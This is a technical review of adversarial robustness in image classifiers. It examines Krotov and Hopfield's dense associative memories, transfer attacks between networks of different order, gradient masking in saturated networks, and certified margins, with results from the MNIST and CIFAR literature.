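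The best evidence that perceptually aligned gradients make a network more robust comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They trained networks on clean images only, with an extra penalty whenever the gradient for a class did not point from the image towards an example of that class. One version used the average of the class's training images as the example, which is much like giving the network a prototype. On CIFAR-10, a standard convolutional network had 0% accuracy under a set of strong attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy rose to 47% with the class averages and 55% with gradients from an image-generating model, close to the 61% of a network adversarially trained for that budget. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 81% and 79%, respectively.

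This supports the idea behind the 2017 paper, though the benefit varied widely. With the same class averages, a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, reached only 14% under the L2 attacks and 0.2% under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255.

Part of the connection is a theorem. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, considered the surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all possible images. Add a little random noise $u$ to an image, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that points off this surface. They compared how much each changes the network's output $f$:

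$$\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho .$$

For very small noise, they proved that this holds exactly when at most a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's squared length points off the surface. Gradients that resemble realistic changes therefore occur together with low sensitivity to unrealistic ones. But the result concerns a ratio, so a network can meet the condition and still be very sensitive to realistic changes, as in the two-prototype case, where the perturbation had the same shape whether it was large or tiny.

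Experiments support this. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports legible gradients in networks that were adversarially trained with only a small perturbation budget and aren't highly robust. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked several MNIST classifiers in many ways and looked at the smallest L2 perturbations that worked. One was their own "analysis by synthesis" model, which learns to generate each digit and picks the digit that best explains the image. The binary version first turns every pixel black or white. The accuracies below are for the strongest combination of attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

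| Classifier | What the smallest L2 perturbations look like | Accuracy, L2 budget 1.5 | Accuracy, L∞ budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | Almost invisible | 8% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Some are blends of two digits | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | Visible, but with little meaning | 35% | 88% |
| Analysis by synthesis | Often close to a second digit | 80% | 8% |
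| Analysis by synthesis, binary version | Often close to a second digit | 39% | 77% |

Under the L∞ budget, the most robust of the four defended classifiers has the least meaningful perturbations, while the ordinary analysis-by-synthesis model has legible perturbations but little robustness. In Schott and colleagues' version of the noise-to-digit experiment, the adversarially trained network confidently classified images that people couldn't recognise, so a network can resist small perturbations of real digits and still be fooled by rubbish images.

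The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image, and Schott and colleagues remark that it produces blends "almost by design". Its robustness is also easy to overestimate. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), it kept 78% accuracy against a standard gradient attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5. Its true robust accuracy can't be that high, because with pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which can have only one label. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled the classifier.

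A more recent defence had both interpretable gradients and gradient masking. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores and takes a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. Starting from a blank image and following the gradient towards "cat" produced cat-like features, much as in the noise-to-digit experiment. This seemed to show that the classifier used features people recognise and that attacks on it could get useful gradients.

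Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. The random noise and CrossMax made the loss so uneven that small steps went in the wrong direction, even though a long, unrestricted search could still reach an image of a cat. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and transferred the resulting adversarial images to the original defence. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws and took more steps.

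With an L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under the standard attacks. It fell to 54% under PGD with 500 steps, to 33% with the transfer from the averaged version, and to 11% with all the improvements. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures come from 100 test images per data set and replace those from an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed perturbations larger than the budget. A second attack that some of the team developed separately gave similar results, 14% and 16%.

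Some of the successful perturbations had recognisable features when magnified. One that turned a cat into a dog looked dog-like in places, although it changed no pixel by more than 8/255.

The defence isn't an associative memory, and Krotov and Hopfield's classifier has neither random noise nor CrossMax. The classifier's gradients could still mislead an attacker for other reasons, such as a saturated tanh. The legible digits it produces in an unrestricted search don't rule that out.

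## 2017–2018: the claim that attacks do not transfer to high-order networks

Krotov and Hopfield tested whether images that fool one of the same four MNIST networks also fool the others, and concluded that adversarial images made on low-order networks do not fool high-order ones. Transfer is a more direct test of robustness than legibility, because a network can produce legible adversarial images and still be easy to fool.

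A transfer attack does not require the target network's weights, so a network that resists such attacks would be useful even if a white-box attack could still defeat it.

### Four networks and four sets of images

Each of the four networks, of orders 2, 3, 20 and 30, was used to make adversarial versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. As with the boundary images, each image was moved towards the network's second-ranked label, but this time one step past the boundary, so that the network gave it that label. The table gives each network's error rate on all four sets of adversarial images.

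| Images | Tested on n = 2 | Tested on n = 3 | Tested on n = 20 | Tested on n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on n = 2 | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.07% | 3.44% |
| Made on n = 3 | 33.9% | 99% | 8.71% | 3.32% |
| Made on n = 20 | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.77% |
| Made on n = 30 | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |
| Clean test images | 1.51% | 1.44% | 1.61% | 1.80% |

The order-30 network correctly classified about 97% of the adversarial images made at orders 2 and 3. It made about 160 more errors per 10,000 on the order-2 images than on clean digits, while the order-3 network made nearly 5,000 more. The order-20 network's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to about 9% on the order-2 images, so *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* slightly overstates the result when it says that low-order images are "unable to fool" higher-order models.

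Attacks can also transfer between high-order networks. Adversarial images made with the order-30 network fooled the order-20 network 57% of the time. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that images from low-order networks rarely fool high-order ones.

Every network misclassified about 99% of its own images, because they were made by pushing digits over that network's decision boundary. Krotov and Hopfield attribute the other 1% to clean digits that the network had already got wrong. Its second choice for such a digit is often the right answer, so pushing the image over the boundary corrects the mistake. Judging by the figures, this was true of roughly 70% of each network's mistakes.

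These same-network results are white-box attacks, and they worked as reliably at order 30 as at order 2. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) likewise interpret the experiment as showing that high-order networks resist examples transferred from lower orders but still misclassify examples generated against them. They call for more work on how resistance depends on the order. The white-box results don't show this, because the attack changed each image without limit until the label changed, and so would have succeeded against a very robust network too.

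### A weak attack

An image that stops one step past a boundary is about as weak as an adversarial image can be, because the network used to make it scores the wrong label only slightly above the right one. If a second network had almost the same boundary, shifted slightly one way or the other at random, only about half of the images would land on the wrong side of it. The order-3 network's 51% error rate on order-2 images is therefore roughly what two very similar boundaries would produce.

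Transfer between orders 2 and 3 is a partial control because it shows that even these weak images can fool a network other than the one used to generate them. But both networks are in the feature regime, and similar networks tend to share adversarial examples. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes a study of eight deep classifiers by Rozsa and colleagues, in which adversarial examples transferred better between networks with similar structures.

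A second order-30 network, trained from a different random start, would have been a stronger control. If images made on one order-30 network rarely fooled the other, the low error rates at order 30 would need an explanation other than the difference between features and prototypes. This is a real possibility, because images made at order 20 fooled the two low-order networks 45% and 64% of the time but the order-30 network only 6% of the time, even though the order-20 and order-30 networks both rely largely on prototypes.

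Low transfer also doesn't show how much more robust the target is. Suppose that, along a typical path, the order-2 network changes its label after an L2 change of 2.0 and the order-30 network after 2.1. With steps of 0.05, an image one step past the order-2 boundary doesn't reach the order-30 boundary, so the transfer rate is zero even though the order-30 network tolerates only 5% more change. If the order-30 network changed its label at 4.0, the transfer rate would still be zero. An experiment could distinguish these cases by moving the images further past the order-2 boundary and recording the order-30 network's error rate at each distance.

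### The missing perturbation sizes

Adversarial images made with the order-30 network fooled the order-2 network 38% of the time, while those made with the order-2 network fooled the order-30 network only 3% of the time. Krotov and Hopfield's explanation is that an image made with the order-2 network is the original digit with some speckle, which a prototype network can still match to the right digit. They say an image made with the order-30 network contains real features of the second digit, which any classifier might detect.

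The size of the changes could explain much of the same asymmetry. The order-30 images seem to involve larger changes, which are more likely to push an image over another network's boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Without measured sizes, the two explanations can't be separated. Multiplying the number of steps by their fixed length would have given rough L2 distances with almost no extra work.

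Those distances might have been better evidence than the transfer rates. If a strong attack designed to find the smallest changes still needed much larger ones for the order-30 network than for the order-2 network, that would directly show greater robustness. Comparing transfer at equal distances would then show whether the content of the changes also matters.

### Rubbish images and confidence

The second transfer experiment used rubbish images. Krotov and Hopfield used each of the four networks to generate 100 images per digit from noise, which gave four sets of 1,000 images. Rubbish images have no correct label, so the experiment measured the networks' confidence instead of their error rates.

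They converted the ten outputs $Y_\alpha$, which lie between −1 and +1, into probabilities with a softmax:

$$P_\alpha=\frac{\exp(\beta_{\text{sm}}Y_\alpha)}{\sum_{\gamma=1}^{10}\exp(\beta_{\text{sm}}Y_\gamma)}.$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It is 10% when all ten outputs are equal and approaches 100% when one is far larger than the rest. The constant $\beta_{\text{sm}}$ determines how much larger that output must be for confidence to be high, and is separate from the inverse temperature inside the tanh.

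Krotov and Hopfield chose $\beta_{\text{sm}}$ so that average confidence would match accuracy on clean digits, about 98.5%. If the outputs were exactly at their training targets, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other nine, the condition would be

$$\frac{e^{\beta_{\text{sm}}}}{e^{\beta_{\text{sm}}}+9e^{-\beta_{\text{sm}}}}\approx0.985,$$

which gives $\beta_{\text{sm}}\approx3.2$. They used this value for all four networks. The average confidences were as follows.

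| Images grown from noise | Tested on n = 2 | Tested on n = 3 | Tested on n = 20 | Tested on n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on n = 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Made on n = 3 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Made on n = 20 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 25.2% |
| Made on n = 30 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The contrast is much sharper than in the first experiment. When the order-2 network classifies speckle with 98.5% confidence, the order-3 network does too, but the networks of orders 20 and 30 give no class more confidence than any other. Every network classifies the recognisable digits made at order 30 with high confidence.

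Krotov and Hopfield compare the 10% confidences to a person's immediate recognition that the speckle is meaningless. A simpler explanation is the threshold in the high-order networks. At order 30, with a threshold of 600 pixels of overlap, a memory with an overlap of 250 contributes about $10^{-11}$ to the input of the tanh. If no memory comes close to the threshold, all ten outputs are practically zero and the confidence is 10%. This fits the report that the conclusions held for every $\beta_{\text{sm}}$ from 2 to $10^7$. At $10^7$, a lead of one millionth by one output over the others would have produced almost complete confidence, so the outputs must have been equal to about seven decimal places.

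It is sensible to reject an image that matches no memory, but an image can also fall below the threshold because its contrast is low. Halving the contrast of a digit halves its overlap with every memory. An overlap of 700 becomes 350, and its contribution at order 30 falls from about 100 to less than a millionth. By this arithmetic, a faded 3 that anyone could read would get a confidence of about 10%, the same as speckle. Contrast could account for some of the original result if the rubbish images were fainter than real digits.

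The experiment's own images made at order 20 also show that low confidence at order 30 is a poor guide to whether a person would see a digit. People can recognise these images as digits without labels, but the order-30 network's average confidence on them was only 25%.

Clean images give similar evidence. When Krotov and Hopfield fitted $\beta_{\text{sm}}$ to each network's outputs, they got 4.7, 4.6 and 4 for orders 2, 3 and 20, but 26 for order 30. The value for order 30 is so large because that network's outputs for some real digits are close together. Errors on clean digits still become rarer as confidence rises, but at the common value of 3.2, the order-30 network would be less confident about real digits than its accuracy warrants.

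### A high-order network as a detector

Krotov and Hopfield proposed using a high-order network to protect another classifier that is more accurate but easier to fool. Both networks would classify each image. If the high-order network had low confidence, the system would discard the image as junk. If it had high confidence but the two labels differed, the system would use the more accurate network's label.

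This rule would block low-order rubbish images, but it handles boundary images badly. If an attacker alters a 3 until the accurate network classifies it as an 8, the high-order network may still confidently and correctly classify it as a 3. Because the two networks disagree, the system accepts the accurate network's answer, 8, and the attack succeeds. The rule overrides the high-order network in the cases where its 97% accuracy on transferred images would have helped.

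An order-30 network would guard an order-2 network better if any disagreement between them were treated as a warning. They can disagree about a clean digit only if at least one is wrong, so disagreement would cause false alarms on at most 3.3% of clean test digits. Among the boundary images made at order 2, the order-2 network is wrong on 98.9% and the order-30 network is right on 96.6%, so the two must disagree on at least 95%. Discarding images that the order-30 network classifies with low confidence would add more false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many clean digits would be rejected this way.

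Even this improved detector relies on the attacker not trying to evade it. Someone with access to both networks could add the two losses and change the image until both networks gave the same wrong label. Krotov and Hopfield did not test such an attack. Images made only to fool the order-30 network fooled the order-2 network 38% of the time, though not necessarily into the same wrong label.

### Attackers with their own high-order network

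An attacker without access to the victim's weights could also train a high-order substitute. Krotov and Hopfield anticipated this and argued that adversarial images made with such a substitute would not be a security problem, because networks' labels for them agree with human perception.

This is a good reply for images grown from noise, because a network that labels a picture of a 3 as a 3 has made no mistake, even if the picture came from an attacker. The reply is less convincing for altered test digits. Krotov and Hopfield argued that any learning algorithm, or any person, should misclassify a substantial fraction of the order-30 images because those images share features with both digits. If so, part of the 57% error rate at order 20 reflects images with no clear correct label. But they tested no people, and the order-30 network still gave the correct label to 94% of the images made at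 order 20. Either those images contain few real features of the second digit, or a classifier can label them correctly despite such features.

The reply also depends on averages, but an attacker can choose a digit close to the decision boundary, where a change too faint to confuse a person may be enough to change the network's classification.

### What besides steepness might matter

Across the four networks, both the steepness of the energy and the training procedure change with the order. Krotov and Hopfield also replaced the ReLUs in ordinary deep networks with steeper polynomial activations. These modified networks coped with adversarial images better than ReLU networks but worse than dense associative memories. Krotov and Hopfield give no figures for this comparison, but they conclude that other parts of the training algorithm must matter.

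Since a dense associative memory is almost equivalent to a feedforward network with a polynomial activation, the differences in training may well explain the reported failure of attacks to transfer. These differences include the steeper cost function, the temperature and the limits on the weights. Training networks of several orders with the same cost function, and then one order with several cost functions, would show how much the order and the cost function each contribute.

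Prototypes and steepness might also have separate effects. McAlister and colleagues studied the classical order-2 network and set its connections with Hopfield's original rule instead of backpropagation. When they stored many noisy versions of the same pattern, the network formed a stable state that represented the whole group, although they had not stored that state. This kind of prototype differs from those in the MNIST classifier, but it shows that prototypes can form without a steep energy. An order-2 classifier built around prototypes would therefore be a useful comparison.

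The 2018 journal version presents the best order as a compromise between adversarial robustness and generalization. At every order in the experiments, both features and prototypes contribute to the choice of label, but Krotov and Hopfield call this voting "undemocratic" because prototypes count for more as the order rises. In the limit of infinite order, only the best match counts and the network becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. They compare this limit to radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond to inputs near a stored template. Those networks resist adversarial examples but generalize poorly. On this view, orders of 20 to 30 are high enough to reduce the adversarial problem while still allowing features to help with unfamiliar handwriting.

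### Beyond fully connected networks and digits

The journal version limits its comparison with human vision to MNIST. Like the preprint, it leaves convolutional networks and adversarial training to future work. Krotov and Hopfield chose fully connected networks because they expected adversarial problems to be more severe in those networks.

Microsoft Research's *Dense Associative Memories and Deep Learning* (2018), a recorded talk by Krotov, proposes handling more complex images by using the output of a standard convolutional network to drive a dense associative memory. The abstract describes this design as a potential way to mitigate adversarial images but gives no results.

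The MNIST experiments provide little evidence about whether this would work, because the memory would compare features instead of pixels. A convolutional network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in its features. If an attacker uses this to move the features of a cat close to the stored features of a dog, a steep memory will match them to the dog with high confidence. The memory could correct only changes that remained small in the network's features.

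More recent work on photographs also suggests that adversarial examples made for one network can fool a very different kind of classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) trained classifiers on hand-designed features of clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on images made to fool VGG, a deep convolutional network. It concluded that the hand-designed features gave no defence. It also tested the same images on AlexNet, another deep network, as a baseline for ordinary transfer. By contrast, Krotov and Hopfield's transfer tables include only dense associative memories, both as sources of attacks and as targets, and use the low-order ones to represent all ReLU networks.

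## From 2017: do steep energies give robustness or only useless gradients?

A gradient-based attack can succeed on one network and fail on another whose decision boundary is equally close to the image, because the second network's gradient is so flat that the attack never moves. Determining whether a steep energy makes a network more robust or only makes its gradients useless to an attacker requires checking how the order $n$ enters the gradient and whether it also moves the boundary.

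### Where the gradient can vanish

In the feedforward form of the classifier, the input to the tanh for class $\alpha$ is $g_\alpha=\sum_\mu\xi_\alpha^\mu f(o^\mu)$, and the output is $Y_\alpha=\tanh g_\alpha$. For one image with targets $t_\alpha$, the chain rule gives the derivative of the cost with respect to pixel $i$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v_i}=\sum_{\alpha}\underbrace{2m\,(Y_\alpha-t_\alpha)^{2m-1}}_{\text{output error}}\;\underbrace{(1-Y_\alpha^2)}_{\text{tanh slope}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{\mu}\xi_\alpha^\mu f'(o^\mu)\,\xi_i^\mu}_{\text{matching memories}} .$$

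Any of the three factors can be close to zero, and each for a different reason.

An output's contribution to the cost gradient shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target, and a high cost exponent makes it negligible well before then. At $m=30$ the error is raised to the power 59, so an error of 0.1 contributes about $10^{-59}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. A standard FGSM attack tries to raise the cost of the correct label. If all ten outputs were within 0.1 of their targets, it would compute a gradient of exactly zero and leave the digit unchanged. Krotov and Hopfield avoided this problem by lowering the cost of the second-choice label instead. That label's output usually starts far from its new target of +1, so its error is large.

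The tanh slope shrinks like $4e^{-2|g_\alpha|}$ as $|g_\alpha|$ grows. The tanh rounds to ±1 once $|g_\alpha|$ passes about 9 in single precision or about 19 in double precision, and code that computes the slope as $1-Y_\alpha^2$ then returns exactly zero. One very good match can saturate all ten outputs at once, because a prototype of a 3 pushes the output for 3 up and the other nine down.

The rectified polynomial is flat below zero, so a memory with a negative overlap adds nothing to the gradient. At high order, a memory with a small positive overlap adds almost nothing. At order 30, with a threshold of 600 pixels, an overlap of 10 gives $(10/600)^{28}$, or about $10^{-50}$. If no memory has a larger overlap with a faint noise image, the whole gradient is about that small.

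Dividing each gradient by its length, as Krotov and Hopfield did, solves part of the problem, because a gradient of length $10^{-20}$ then moves the image as far as one of length 1. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues include the same normalisation when they describe a standard attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. But normalisation can't recover the direction of a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero. In single precision, it can fail even before the gradient itself rounds to zero, because computing the length means squaring each entry. Entries of $10^{-23}$ are still nonzero, but their squares round to zero, and so does the computed length.

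Steep energies can also produce numbers too large to store. Overlaps of 60 and 50 raised to the 30th power are about $2\times10^{53}$ and $9\times10^{50}$. Both exceed the single-precision limit, so the computer stores both as infinity, and the stored values no longer show which memory matches better. Double precision overflows only at larger values, but McAlister and colleagues point out that a network of 10,000 neurons can produce values of $10^{120}$ at order 30.

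To fix this, McAlister and colleagues first divide the overlaps by the number of neurons. For a network of 784 neurons, the two powers become about $3\times10^{-34}$ and $10^{-36}$, which single precision can represent, and the ratio between them is still 237. However, an overlap of 20 now gives a power that rounds to zero. They consider this the milder failure because the computation can continue and trained memories usually match the data well. That is reasonable for training, but a zero is the worst possible result for an attacker.

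The attacker can avoid both failures by dividing every overlap by the largest one before taking the power. For positive overlaps, $f'$ is a pure power, so the division multiplies each sum over memories by the same constant and doesn't change its direction.

### Two memories and a boundary that stays put

The simplest case has two memory vectors, $\xi^A$ and $\xi^B$, one for each class. Both have length 1 and their inner product is zero. An image has an overlap of 0.6 with $\xi^A$ and 0.5 with $\xi^B$.

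The network chooses A as long as $f(o^A)>f(o^B)$. Since $f$ increases with the overlap, this is the same as $o^A>o^B$, and the boundary lies where the overlaps tie. The cheapest way to get there is to lower one overlap by 0.05 and raise the other by 0.05:

$$\delta=0.05\,(\xi^B-\xi^A),\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.07 .$$

This result does not depend on the order $n$. A network of order 30 is exactly as easy to fool as one of order 2 if the attacker knows in which direction to perturb the input.

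The order does change the confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.55, so each overlap is divided by 0.55 before being raised to the power. At order 2, the input to the tanh for class A is 0.18, and so is the output. At order 30, the input is about 12.4, and in single precision the output is exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so an attack that differentiates through the tanh would find nothing, although the boundary is still 0.07 away. With a threshold of 1 instead, the order-30 output would be about $4\times10^{-7}$, so the same image at the same distance from the boundary can get nearly full confidence or almost none.

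The order also changes the direction of the gradient. At order 2, both memories have equal weight, so the gradient points straight at the nearest part of the boundary. At order 30, $\xi^A$ has 165 times the weight of $\xi^B$, so the attack spends most of its path erasing $\xi^A$ and only begins to add $\xi^B$ near the end. With very small steps, it meets the boundary where both overlaps are about 0.513. That point is 0.088 from the start, about 25% further than the nearest part of the boundary.

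Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 paper doesn't report how far each image moved. If it had, the order-30 network could have looked more robust than the order-2 network even if the two had identical decision boundaries. A fair comparison needs an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point.

### What the order can change

Steepness can move the boundary when several memories contribute to a class's score. The table gives the L2 distance to the boundary for two images, again with memories of length 1 at right angles to one another. The network assigns both images to A at either order.

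| Overlaps with the image | Distance at order 2 | Distance at very high order |
|---|---|---|
| One A memory at 0.6, ten B memories at 0.05 each | 0.030 | 0.39 |
| Ten A memories at 0.2 each, one B memory at 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.0095 |

For the first image, a steep energy helps a great deal. At order 2, the ten weak B memories add up to 0.5, nearly enough to win, and an attacker can raise all of them slightly at once. At very high order, their number doesn't matter, and the attacker has to raise one of them all the way past the A memory. For the second image, a steep energy hurts. The ten A memories win comfortably at order 2, but at very high order only the narrow gap between 0.2 and 0.19 counts.

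So a steeper energy doesn't always widen the margin, even with the memories held fixed. Which case is more typical of handwritten digits depends on the trained network, so it can't be derived from the algebra.

Training at a different order also produces different memories, and their similarity to each other affects the margin. Suppose that an image equals one memory, that both memories have squared length $N$, and that their inner product is $qN$. The distance to a tie between them is

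$$\frac{N-qN}{\sqrt{2N(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{N(1-q)}{2}} .$$

For 784 pixels, this is 19.8 if the memories are orthogonal ($q=0$) and 8.9 if $q=0.8$. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a different attractor network, where the smallest successful perturbation is along the difference between two stored states, and orthogonal states give a larger margin than positively correlated ones. If training at high order makes the prototypes of different digits less alike, it could therefore increase robustness even if the steep function contributes nothing at test time.

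The closest thing to a control for this is Krotov and Hopfield's test of steep activations in ordinary deep networks. The modified networks still did worse than dense associative memories, so a more nonlinear activation did not fully solve the problem. It might have if adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, which was the idea Krotov and Hopfield started from.

Even their improvement over ReLU networks is hard to interpret. Steep activations make gradients tiny over much of the image space, so the modified networks might have done better than the ReLU networks only because the small gradients weakened the attack. Krotov and Hopfield wrote that these results needed "further comprehensive investigation".

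### The margin when the best match decides

As $n$ grows without limit, the label becomes that of the memory with the largest overlap, provided each memory supports a single class. One can calculate the margin in this limit without gradients.

Let $c$ be the chosen class. To change the label, a perturbation $\delta$ has to bring some memory $\nu$ of another class level with every memory of class $c$. Catching up with one particular memory $\mu$ requires

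$$(\xi^\nu-\xi^\mu)\cdot\delta\;\ge\;o^\mu-o^\nu .$$

The left side can't exceed $\|\xi^\nu-\xi^\mu\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The perturbation must therefore be at least as long as the overlap gap divided by the distance between the two memories. The attacker may choose the easiest rival $\nu$, but that rival has to catch up with even the hardest $\mu$:

$$\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\notin c}\;\max_{\mu\in c}\;\frac{o^\mu-o^\nu}{\|\xi^\mu-\xi^\nu\|_2}.$$

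This is a certificate, a distance within which no attack can succeed. With 2,000 memories, computing it takes 2,000 overlaps per image and a table of distances between memories, which only has to be computed once. In the two-memory example it gives exactly 0.07. With more memories it may be smaller than the true margin, because one perturbation has to satisfy all the inequalities together. Solving a small quadratic optimisation problem for each rival gives the exact value.

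For an L∞ budget, the distance in the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute differences. Nayebi and Ganguli derived this version for an image that coincides with one of two orthogonal prototypes in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). They noticed that the margin is larger when a prototype has a few large entries and many near zero. In their simulations, the ratio of the margin to the average entry size was almost 40% higher for such prototypes than for prototypes with normally distributed entries.

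At a finite order such as 30, however, the other memories can together outweigh the best match. If all 2,000 memories had equally strong class entries, the best match would be certain to outweigh the rest combined only if its overlap were about 30% larger than any of theirs, since $1999^{1/29}\approx1.30$.

A more conservative certificate works at any order. A perturbation of length $r$ changes the overlap with memory $\mu$ by at most $r\|\xi^\mu\|_2$. To compare class $c$ with a rival class $a$, the certificate lowers each overlap that favours $c$ and raises each overlap that favours $a$ by this maximum, then recomputes $g_c-g_a$. If the difference stays positive for all nine rivals, the label cannot change within distance $r$. In the two-memory example, this certifies a distance of 0.05, below the true distance of 0.07.

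Sampling gradients near the image can't replace such a calculation. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed this for CLEVER, a score that uses gradients at random points near an image to estimate how fast a network's output can change. Rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels before it enters an ordinary network makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then rates the network as highly robust, though it is practically as easy to fool as before. Goodfellow warned that saturated sigmoid units could have the same effect through rounding error, and a saturated tanh could too.

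### The dispute over saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli proposed saturation as a defence in the same year as Krotov and Hopfield's robustness paper. They drew inspiration from the branching input fibres of biological neurons, parts of which act more like switches than adders. Small changes to a switch's input don't affect its output, so they can't accumulate across hundreds of pixels as they do in a linear sum.

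They trained MNIST networks with an extra penalty that pushed each unit towards the flat parts of its activation function, then attacked them with FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.25. A saturated network with sigmoid units kept 94.4% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for an adversarially trained version and 0% for an ordinary one. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5%. None of the saturated networks were trained on adversarial examples.

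Longer attacks failed as well. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli could not turn a 3 into a 7 after 30 million gradient steps, with no limit on how much the image could change. Attacks on the ordinary networks usually succeeded within ten steps. Nayebi and Ganguli measured how flat the saturated networks' responses were, and argued that the flatness protected them because an attacker would struggle to cross the flat regions.

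An attacker who may change every pixel freely can paint a 7. The unlimited attack's failure to find one in 30 million steps should therefore have been a warning that the attack itself was faulty.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, found the fault within weeks. They trained their own saturated sigmoid network, which had 97.2% accuracy on clean digits and 96.6% under FGSM. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged. The few nonzero entries were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network.

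They then reduced the steepness of the sigmoids, but only while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a saturated ReLU network, the problem came from the softmax at the output. Scaling down its inputs during the attack cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they could not be certain the same attack would break the original networks. But they closely reproduced the reported robustness and then removed almost all of it without changing the network under attack, so there is little reason to think saturation gave any protection.

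Useless gradients still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that floating-point limits caused zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data, and used a modified loss to avoid them.

In a dense associative memory, the inverse temperature $\beta$ acts like the steepness of the sigmoids, and the gradients are even simpler to repair. The same tanh acts on every class, so removing it does not change which class wins. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient of $g_a-g_c$, the difference between the two classes' inputs to the tanh. This removes the output error and the tanh slope from the formula, leaving only the sum over memories.

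There is good evidence that the 2017 networks were less saturated than Nayebi and Ganguli's. Krotov and Hopfield's attack pushed almost every correctly classified digit across the order-30 network's boundary, which would have been impossible if most of the gradients had been zero. The steep loss function may be the reason. At $m=30$, an output of 0.3 with a target of 1 adds only $0.7^{60}$, or about $5\times10^{-10}$, to the loss, so further training barely changes that output. Most outputs could then stay where the tanh still has a usable slope.

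### How to recognise gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. From this work came five warning signs that researchers still look for:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
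- an attack that doesn't use the target's gradients beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients found none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack works properly. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that the attack should succeed more often as the number of steps increases.

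One can also inspect the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction $u$ with the slope measured from two nearby points,

$$\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x-\eta u)}{2\eta},$$

using ten directions per image and values of $\eta$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$. Agreement isn't enough, because in a fully saturated network both slopes are zero and agree perfectly. *DRIFT* therefore also reports the length of the gradient, which had a median of 1.67 for the defence that it tested.

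A network can pass several of these checks and still be masking its gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, argued that masking is a matter of degree and ran the checks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained normally except for a cap on the size of its weight updates. At a budget of 8/255, PGD reduced its accuracy further than a gradient-free attack did, as expected (11.5% versus 41%), and an unlimited attack reduced it to zero. However, a stronger set of attacks also reduced it to 0% within the 8/255 budget.

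*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a randomised defence that showed none of the five signs of gradient masking but owed most of its apparent robustness to it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found four defences in which one part of the loss dominated the gradient and pointed it in a poor direction, again without a clear warning sign. Something similar could happen in a dense associative memory, where unsaturated outputs would dominate the gradient even if they belonged to irrelevant digits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items on its longer checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

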